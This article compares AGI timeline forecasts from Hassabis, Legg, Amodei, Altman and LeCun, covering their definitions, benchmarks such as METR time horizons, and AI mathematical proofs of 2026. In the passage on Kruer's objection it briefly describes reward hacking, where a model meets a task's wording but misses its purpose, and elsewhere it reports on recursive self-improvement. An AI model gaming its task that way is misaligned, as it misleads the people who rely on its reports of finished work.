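# Demis Hassabis's AGI timeline compared with those of Legg, Altman, Amodei, LeCun, Metaculus and expert surveys

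## What has Hassabis forecast, and for what kind of system?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models. He was a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist before he started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, according to Gizmodo. Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's leading Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hassabis won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein structures, according to the World Economic Forum's *Demis Hassabis*.

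Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, announced that he would become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while still leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. He told staff that artificial general intelligence felt "close at hand". Nearly all of his public forecasts therefore date from his years as chief executive of a company with AI products to sell.

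Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human cognitive ability in every area, unlike a system such as AlphaGo, which plays only Go. Today's leading AI systems build on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that first learn to predict text and then learn other skills in further training. Forecasters disagree about how much of human ability a machine must match to count as AGI, so a forecast date means little without the forecaster's definition.

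Comparing forecasts also requires care with dates. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, with the other half of the probability falling later or on never. Someone who says "three to five years" has not given a median. The range might hold nearly all of the probability, or it might be a rough central guess. A forecast of "in N years" also has to be converted to a calendar date. "Five years away" means January 2030 if said in January 2025, and January 2031 if said a year later. Repeating the phrase every January therefore makes the forecast date a year later each time, although the wording stays the same.

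### The dated forecasts

Hassabis mostly gives his forecasts on stage and in interviews, and his wording varies. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reported the earliest forecast in the table below, which Hassabis made at a Wall Street Journal conference. He spoke to the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz in January 2025, and again a year later at Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, for Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. The World Economic Forum published a transcript of his Davos panel, and in June McDowell (2026) published a transcript of a conversation held at Stanford in May.

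Hassabis's other statements are easiest to find second-hand. The Marketing AI Institute summarised his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* summarised one with the news site Axios. CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI* quotes his speech at a summit in India, and Versolexis has a transcript of his talk with the podcaster Harry Stebbings. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the latest figure, which appeared in a Wall Street Journal profile by Ben Cohen.

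| Said | Occasion | Forecast | Calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal conference | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | about 2026 to 2033 | Bove |
| January 2025 | Big Technology interview | "probably three to five years away" | early 2028 to early 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| July 2025 | Lex Fridman podcast | 50% chance by 2030 | even odds by 2030 | Marketing AI Institute |
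| December 2025 | Axios interview | five to ten years | late 2030 to late 2035 | TeamDay |
| January 2026 | Davos panel | "still on the same kind of timeline" (50% by the end of the decade) | even odds by about 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| January 2026 | Big Technology podcast at Davos | "five to 10 years away" | early 2031 to early 2036 | Kantrowitz |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | early 2031 to early 2034 | CEOInterviews |
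| April 2026 | Harry Stebbings interview | "very good chance" within the next five years | by April 2031 | Versolexis |
| May 2026 | Stanford | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal profile | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

Only the Fridman interview and the Davos panel include numerical odds. At Davos, the chair, *Economist* editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and he accepted the figure without repeating it. That puts his median at about 2030, since the decade ends with 2029 or 2030 depending on how one counts. He told Stebbings that he had a probability distribution over the timing. His "very good chance" within five years presumably means better than even, so his median in April 2026 was before April 2031. His other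 statements give ranges without odds. The range of two to three years that he gave in October 2026 may be his median or only the period he thinks most likely.

Hassabis's forecast moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. In January 2025 his window ended in early 2030. By that December it began in late 2030, and it still did in February 2026. His October 2026 window falls entirely within the one he gave in January 2025, so someone who had heard only those two interviews would conclude that he had simply narrowed his forecast.

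How much he shortened his timeline in 2026 depends on the starting point. According to Kanchwala, the Wall Street Journal profile put his estimate from earlier in the year at three to five years, while other outlets disputed that trajectory, citing the longer windows he gave at Davos and in India. Three to five years fits his May forecast of 2030, plus or minus a year. The middle of his range moved by roughly a year from that forecast, or by about four years from the five to ten years he gave in January.

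### All the cognitive capabilities of the human mind

Hassabis defines AGI as a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities humans have. In February 2026 he said this definition had never changed, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He uses the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible.

The word "all" makes this a demanding standard. Hassabis told Kantrowitz at Davos that the system must be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just prove one, or with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity. In the arts, it must be able to found a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart could, rather than only produce a pastiche. He also included physical intelligence, the control over the body that elite athletes have, and said that robotics was still well short of it. He thought the systems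 of January 2026 were "nowhere near" such invention, however many Erdős problems (open questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind) they solved.

Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because Einstein and Feynman did their work with human brains and he reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His answer works for each ability separately but less well for the combination, because a machine with the abilities of Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic gymnast would outdo every person who has lived. His bar is certainly far above what Legg calls minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do, so a later date from Hassabis need not mean that he expects slower progress.

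Hassabis's demanding definition of AGI may also explain an apparent inconsistency in the table. At the same Davos meeting, he accepted even odds of AGI by the end of the decade and also said it was five to ten years away, which means 2031 at the earliest. He gave the longer estimate right after talking about athletes and robots, whereas the panel question mentioned only cognitive capabilities. The two answers are compatible if the extra years are for robotics. However, he did not draw that distinction himself, and he may equally well have been speaking loosely on stage.

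The Einstein test is an experiment to test the inventive part of his definition. Engineers would train a system only on what people knew up to a cut-off year, before Einstein's later work, and then see whether it arrived at that work by itself. Accounts differ on the year. Asia Business Daily quotes Hassabis in India in February 2026 as saying 1911. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces the same version to an interview in Bangalore on 17 February, in which the theory to rediscover was general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. But InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Wall Street Journal profile, gives a cut-off of 1901 and says the system would have to produce the papers of 1905, Einstein's "miracle year".

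He may well have used both versions, since each leaves four years between the data and the discovery. Data up to 1911 would already include special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, so the system would have to find one further theory. The 1901 version would require several results in different parts of physics. Hassabis had raised the underlying idea before either version, in January 2025, when he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, or could have invented Go rather than just play it.

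Passing the test would not prove that a system is AGI by Hassabis's fuller definition, although Zaruko treats it as proof. A system might rederive general relativity and still make simple arithmetic mistakes or be unable to carry out a plan over several years, so failing the test would be more conclusive than passing it.

### One or two missing breakthroughs

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs", and named some candidates. He dwelt on continual learning, a system's ability to keep learning from experience after its training ends. A trained LLM can search the web and use what it finds in an answer, but the underlying model doesn't change. DeepMind had already built systems that kept learning in games. AlphaZero learned from scratch, and AlphaGo Zero also built on knowledge it already had. But games are much less messy than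 the real world, and Hassabis did not know whether those methods would work there. Nobody had yet worked out how to build a large model that changes with use.

Memory is a related gap. A model's context window, the amount of material it can take into account at one time, has to hold everything that might matter, whereas a brain keeps the important things and drops the rest. Hassabis also wanted systems to reason and plan better over long periods. People will spend four years on a degree to get a job ten years off, but the systems of early 2026 could plan only over short spans. He thought long plans would require a world model, an internal model of how the world behaves that lets a system predict the results of actions. Veo, Google's video generator, seemed to him a step towards one because it had learned some intuitive physics of how liquids and objects move.

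A month later, in India, he stressed consistency. Mathrubhumi quotes him as saying that systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary maths. He called this "jaggedness" and said a true general intelligence should not have it.

The hardest item on his list is inventing hypotheses. On the Davos panel he said that coming up with the right question or theory is "much much harder" than solving a problem someone else has posed. He also said that code and mathematics are easier to automate than natural science, partly because one can verify their output, while a predicted chemical compound may need a laboratory experiment, which takes time.

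Hassabis left open whether scaling, meaning larger models with more data and computing power, would supply all this by itself, but said that, if pushed, he would bet on needing new ideas. His examples suggest why. A model that does not change after training will still not change if it is ten times larger, and a longer context window does not select what is worth remembering. He was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI and doubted only whether they would be the whole of it. He said that developers were still getting improvements from existing methods and that DeepMind was pursuing both scaling and new ideas. In April he also named computing power as the biggest bottleneck at the time, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

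His tone changed during the spring. In January he had dismissed Elon Musk's talk of a singularity as "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). In May he closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", by which he meant the era around the arrival of AGI. At Stanford that week he explained that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, had become useful in daily work, and that several developments he had expected later had already arrived. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) adds that he had grown more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. He still expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible.

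Coding agents also matter because they speed up AI research. Hassabis called this "soft self-improvement", meaning that engineers get more done but the systems do not yet improve on their own. In January he had said that it remained to be seen whether AI could improve itself without a human in the loop, and that such a system could speed up progress. By May all the leading laboratories were working on self-improvement.

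Some of the change was deliberate rhetoric. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. He therefore has a motive to mention the early end of his range, and a one-year shift in his forecast does not necessarily mean he has made a new estimate.

Meanwhile, Hassabis's list of missing abilities hardly changed. In January 2025 it included reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the invention of hypotheses. Kostov, in *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030*, drew on a mid-2026 interview to report that the physics of the world, memory, consistency and continual learning remained unsolved. In InternetUA's account of the October profile, Hassabis still distinguishes AGI from current models by its ability to think consistently and propose original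 ideas. If the gaps are much the same and the date is nearer, he probably revised his estimate in 2026 of how quickly researchers, helped by coding agents, will close those gaps.

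## How do the forecasts of Legg, Amodei and Altman compare with his?

Shane Legg is the closest comparison because he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and has watched the same research from inside the company. He also has a longer public record of forecasts than Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, or Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI.

### Legg's date has barely moved since 2011

In a 2011 email interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. On the last day of that year, he restated his forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. The mode is the most likely date, and the mean is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates.

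Legg did not state the median, but it follows from the other two numbers. If the logarithm of the waiting time has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mode is e^(μ − σ²), the median is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Multiplying the square of the mean by the mode cancels σ and leaves e^(3μ), the cube of the median. So:

median = (mean² × mode)^(1/3)

Counting from the start of 2012, Legg's mean is 16 years and his mode is 13, so his median is (16² × 13)^(1/3), or about 14.9 years. That puts it very close to the start of 2027.

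About 43% of that curve's probability fell before the end of 2025, and no AGI arrived in that time. Someone who still trusted the curve would discard those years and rescale the remaining 57% to 100%. The new median is where the original curve reaches about 72%, which is 18.5 years after the start of 2012, in the middle of 2030. The chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is then only about 36%. Starting the curve in 2000 instead moves the median to late 2031.

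Yet in a December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg still gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. After 14 years without AGI, his 2011 forecast would have implied only about a 36% chance by that date, so giving 50% meant he now expected faster progress. Alternatively, he may have lowered the target. In 2011 he was forecasting "roughly human level" AGI and admitted that "human level" was a vague term. Minimal AGI requires only typical human cognitive abilities, which may be less than he had in mind then.

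In 2011 Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned. This was his one earlier deadline, and it passed without a clear success. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, caption images and control a robot arm, came close in 2022, about three years late.

Legg puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so around 2031 to 2034. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He also proposed a test for minimal AGI. The system must first pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a task it fails, and it qualifies only if they find none. This standard is stricter than "minimal" suggests, because a system with uneven abilities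 could do most office work and still fail the test over a single ordinary task.

### Amodei expects existing methods to be nearly enough

Amodei forecasts the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel laureates in most fields and can work autonomously. He describes many copies running at once as a "country of geniuses in a data center". In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer.

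A month later, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when an AI would be as good as a human video editor with six months in the job. Amodei said this would come with the "country of geniuses", which he was about 90% sure would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three, which puts his median at early 2028 or early 2029. The date Anthropic had given a year earlier was now the early end of his range, and he said he would not be surprised if it was off by a year or two.

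He split the remaining 10% evenly between two possibilities. One is outside disruption, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other is that AI masters only tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding, and never quite manages to write a novel or make a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

Amodei and Hassabis disagree most about whether current methods lack something that AGI requires. Since 2017 Amodei has held that new methods matter little compared with computing power, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training and a suitable training objective. He thinks the same is now true of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving a score. He argued that the first GPT model, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalised poorly, and that its successor generalised well after training on a broad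 sample of the web. He expects the same improvement in reinforcement learning as developers train models on a wider range of tasks.

Hassabis lists continual learning among the breakthroughs that AGI may still need. Amodei thinks AI may reach the "country of geniuses" without it. A model can take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, which he compares to days or weeks of human reading, and it learns from that material while it works. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

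Patel was not persuaded. He had tried for years to hand simple text jobs to language models, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rated their work about seven out of ten, and he couldn't coach them to improve as he could an employee. Amodei pointed to programming, where a model can read the whole codebase and doesn't need six months to learn the job. Patel replied that a codebase is a written memory of the job, and that most jobs have nothing like it. That seems right, and it makes programming weak evidence about other office work.

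Patel also asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if it believed its own dates. Amodei answered that when the technology arrives and when it brings in revenue are separate questions. He said customers might take one to five years to turn a "country of geniuses" into trillions of dollars, and a company that bought for the early date and was off by a year would go bankrupt. This answer is coherent, and it means that Anthropic's spending does not show how confident Amodei is in his forecast.

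### Altman and OpenAI put dates on milestones

Altman's forecast is harder to compare because the specific dates he gives are for things short of AGI. In his January 2025 blog post "Reflections", he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood, and that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. The post gives a date only for the agents, though many readers took it as a forecast of AGI in 2025.

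In October 2025, Altman announced two targets on a livestream. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as calling it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. These were research goals, and "plausible" could mean a probability well below 50%.

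OpenAI declared the first target met on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met, but the definition is modest and the claim is believable. The company kept the March 2028 date for the automated researcher.

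Altman's remarks about AGI have grown bolder, but he still gives no date for it. According to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese report on a podcast from July 2026, Altman called AGI very close and said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold. On a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He added that it was hard to form a strong intuition about how fast models much smarter than people would make discoveries. He also called for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help.

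Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than Altman. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended a press briefing on 3 September with the words quoted in the headline. This was not a formal announcement. In the fuller quotations in Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said only that it was "not unreasonable" to feel the era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI was now a marketing term. Brockman offered no test that a model could fail, so his statement can't be scored as a forecast.

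### The order changes once the targets line up

The table lists the targets from least to most demanding. The order is approximate because the targets differ in the kinds of ability they require as well as in difficulty. An automated AI researcher, for instance, needs deeper skills than minimal AGI but a much narrower range of them, and it might still fail at things an office clerk finds easy.

| Target | Forecaster | What the system must do | Date |
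|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | OpenAI | Well-defined research tasks of up to a few days, under direction | September 2026 (OpenAI says it met this) |
| Minimal AGI | Legg | The cognitive tasks most people can typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Advance AI research under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Powerful AI | Amodei | Work autonomously at Nobel-laureate level in most fields | About 50% by early 2028 or early 2029 |
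| Full AGI | Legg | The whole range of human cognition, including new theories | About 2031 to 2034 |
| AGI | Hassabis | Everything the human mind can do, including invention and control of a body | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In early 2026, Hassabis's answers at Davos pointed to AGI in about 2030 or later, compared with 2028 for Legg and 2028 or 2029 for Amodei. Legg's date was for a lower bar, however. Hassabis's definition is close to Legg's full AGI, and the two DeepMind founders agreed on when that would arrive. Legg's range for full AGI was about 2031 to 2034, which is within the 2031 to 2036 window that Hassabis gave in January.

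Definitions explain less of the gap between Hassabis and Amodei. Amodei's standard, a machine at the level of a Nobel laureate in most fields, is not far below Hassabis's, a machine that can do what Einstein did, yet Amodei expected his a year or more sooner. In early 2026 they disagreed about whether AGI still needed breakthroughs and how well skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

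By October most of that disagreement about dates had gone. Hassabis now gives two to three years, which overlaps with the later part of Amodei's range, although Hassabis is forecasting a harder target. His range also ends more than a year before Legg's range for full AGI begins. However, Legg's numbers date from December 2025 and he may well have shortened them too, so the gap does not show that Hassabis has become the more optimistic of the two DeepMind founders.

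### The claims now falling due

The period that Anthropic gave the White House for the arrival of powerful AI starts in late 2026, and a few measurements help in judging whether progress is on schedule. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour.

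Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so this result fits OpenAI's claim to have a research intern. If the doubling continued until March 2028, the horizon would reach nearly 600 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work. A small research project takes about that long, so OpenAI's second target looks reasonable, though a model still fails half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon.

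The larger reservation concerns the models' judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction is good. Amodei's remaining doubt was about tasks like these, whose results are hard to check, and it resembles Hassabis's complaint that systems solve problems much better than they pose them.

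The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best system still falls short on most projects. GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman was presenting when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era, scored about 21%. A system that fails four freelance projects in five does not meet Hassabis's definition of AGI or Legg's definition of full AGI, and it would probably fail Legg's test for minimal AGI as well.

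Anthropic's prediction is therefore partly coming true. AI systems now prove major open theorems, so the predicted level of intellect has arrived on schedule in mathematics. But they can't yet work reliably on their own across most fields, and a few months is a short time to go from 41% of freelance projects to nearly all of them. The "country of geniuses" does not yet exist by the informal test Amodei gave in February, when he said that everyone in Washington would know if it did.

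His later range, which runs to early 2029, looks much safer, mainly because AI has begun to speed up AI research. In February he guessed that coding models made Anthropic's overall progress 15 to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined the company closely in October and concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The two estimates use different methods, but if both are roughly right, AI's effect on the pace of progress grew several-fold in eight months.

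Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Even so, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call it the biggest single reason for shortening their own forecasts. They now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That target is at least as demanding as Amodei's "powerful AI", so their forecasts are as early as his or earlier. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

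## Why does LeCun disagree, and what do forecasting crowds and expert surveys say?

Yann LeCun thinks that the kind of system Hassabis, Amodei and Altman are building will not reach human-level intelligence, however large it becomes. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and he spent 12 years at Meta before leaving in November 2025 to start a company based on this belief. He has a detailed theory but gives few dates. Forecasting crowds and surveyed researchers mostly predict later dates than the lab leaders do, though they don't share a theory of how AI will develop.

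### Why LeCun expects language models to fall short

LeCun's argument starts with why LLMs work so well. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he explains that a model cannot predict the next word in a sentence with certainty, but it can assign a probability to every candidate because there are only so many words. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next video frame, and most of the detail in the real one does not follow from the frames before it. Developers have tried cutting images into small squares and treating them like words, but LeCun says this doesn't work very well.

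He concludes that a system learning about the physical world has to ignore what it cannot predict. Physicists routinely do this. For example, they use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, to calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity without knowing where any particular molecule is. Text already leaves out much of the unpredictable detail, because people chose what to mention when they wrote it.

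A system with a world model can plan by predicting where different actions would lead and searching for a series of them that reaches a goal, even in a situation it has never faced. A pure LLM does no such search, because it produces its answer one token at a time. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which LeCun calls "a very primitive form" of search.

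His last complaint is about the cost of paying experts to write good answers for LLMs to learn from. The possible questions are endless, so a model that seemed brilliant can fail on a version of a question nobody covered. He also wants AI systems to have lasting memory. In a talk from his time at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems with "consistent memory" as well as world models and planning.

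If LeCun is right about what causes these faults, more data and computing power would not remove them. But his planning argument is about pure LLMs, and he accepts that systems which search over candidate answers "are no longer pure LLMs". The leading systems of 2026 also use tools, check their work and learn from trial and error, so the argument fits them less well than the chatbots of 2023.

### What he is building at AMI Labs

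LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two parts that learn together. An encoder E turns an observation x, such as a video frame, into a compact representation E(x). A predictor P then guesses the next representation. With an action a included, training pushes the system towards

P(E(xₜ), aₜ) ≈ E(xₜ₊₁)

The error is the distance between two representations rather than two images, so the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. Measuring error this way also creates the main technical difficulty, which LeCun calls "collapse", where the encoder gives the same output for every frame and prediction becomes perfect but useless. To plan, the system would run the predictor on different imagined series of actions and choose the one that ends closest to the goal. Long plans would need several such models in layers, with the higher ones keeping less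 detail and predicting further ahead.

LeCun left Meta as it turned towards more powerful LLMs, according to Fortune (2025). His new Paris-based company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, reports FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies. LeCun has indicated that the company may have no product for about five years. FutureSearch expects a first public release sooner, with a median forecast of May 2028, but it gives only a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028.

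LeCun argued at a conference in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). That is a good reason to want systems that learn from video, but it doesn't show that JEPA is the way to build them, and AMI Labs hasn't yet released anything that shows this.

### How far he disagrees with Hassabis

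LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he gives no median date. At Davos in January 2025, he made a forecast about methods, saying that the current LLM approach had perhaps three to five years left before something better replaced it, according to TechCrunch. That December, he called people who expected AGI in a year or two "completely delusional". In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he called the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He told Manyika that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" were still missing and that AI would remain a tool for scientists "for a long time".

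These statements rule out AGI in 2027 and leave most of the 2030s open. They fit the five to ten years Hassabis gave in January 2026, when he too thought AGI might need one or two breakthroughs. They are much harder to reconcile with the two to three years he gave in October, because AMI Labs may not even have a product by then.

The two men also agree on much of what is missing. LeCun's list of world models, lasting memory and hierarchical planning nearly matches the one Hassabis gave in January 2025. Fortune (2026) overstated this agreement when it reported that both had said at Davos that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis wants to add to LLMs, whereas LeCun wants to build on something else. If Hassabis is right, the missing parts can be added to existing systems that already help with the research, but if LeCun is right, much of the work has to start again. This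 could easily account for several years' difference in their dates.

Their best-known argument was about the meaning of "general". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people think of themselves as general, but evolution made them specialists, which is why they are so much worse at chess than computers. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains, like AI foundation models, are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers) and could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In response to the chess example, he said it was amazing that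 humans had invented the game at all.

Neither position has much bearing on when AGI might arrive. LeCun accepts that human-level AI is possible and says this is what people really mean by AGI, while Hassabis defines AGI by human abilities, not every possible ability. The Turing-machine argument also doesn't establish how much time and data a system would need. LeCun still objects to the term. The Decoder describes a paper in which he and his colleagues propose replacing it with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" and criticise definitions such as Hassabis's as impossible to measure or inconsistent. The complaint about measurement is somewhat reasonable, since a test for "all" human abilities would never end.

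### What the AI proofs refute

The mathematical results of 2026 are the hardest evidence to reconcile with LeCun's view. By early August OpenAI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. On 8 September the company announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result, which came with a machine-checked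 proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

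These results refute LeCun's claim to Manyika that with LLMs "you must train the system for all situations it may encounter". Nobody could have trained a model on the proof of an open problem, because no proof existed. The results also count against his view that a machine has to search in an abstract space rather than in language. People may search that way, but systems built on language models have now found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for generations.

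His wider argument holds up better, partly because he had already made an exception for proofs. In the same conversation, he noted that a system can rate its own work by running a program or checking a mathematical proof, but that other answers usually need a human judge. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, develops this into a general objection. A theorem is already an exact specification, and specialists have spent years making sure that Lean accepts only valid proofs. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more work than doing the job. Kruer says that a typical processor project has about three engineers specifying and testing the chip for each one designing it. Without an exact specification, a model may satisfy the wording of a task but miss its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

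Physical tasks differ even more from proofs. A failed proof attempt uses some computing time, but a robot's failed attempt takes minutes, may break something and needs a person or system to judge the result. Engineers can let robots practise in a simulator, where results are easy to check. But a simulator is itself a world model, and the robot learns only as much about the real world as the simulator gets right. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest against targets that include controlling a body, such as Hassabis's AGI. It gives much less reason to expect delays to OpenAI's automated AI researcher, because a computer can at least run the code that the researcher writes.

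Some sceptics question even the evidence from mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that AGI would not have needed the gifted mathematician who guided the work for months. He is right about the Riemann proof, for which Alpöge chose the ideas to combine, although Alpöge also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument is less convincing in general, since the agents on the Navier–Stokes problem were autonomous, with mathematicians only directing them. Gowers has a better reason for caution. Models work so much faster than people that if they were better at every part of mathematics, there would be far more results. People also posed all of these problems, so the proofs are little evidence of the ability to ask good questions, which Hassabis considers much harder.

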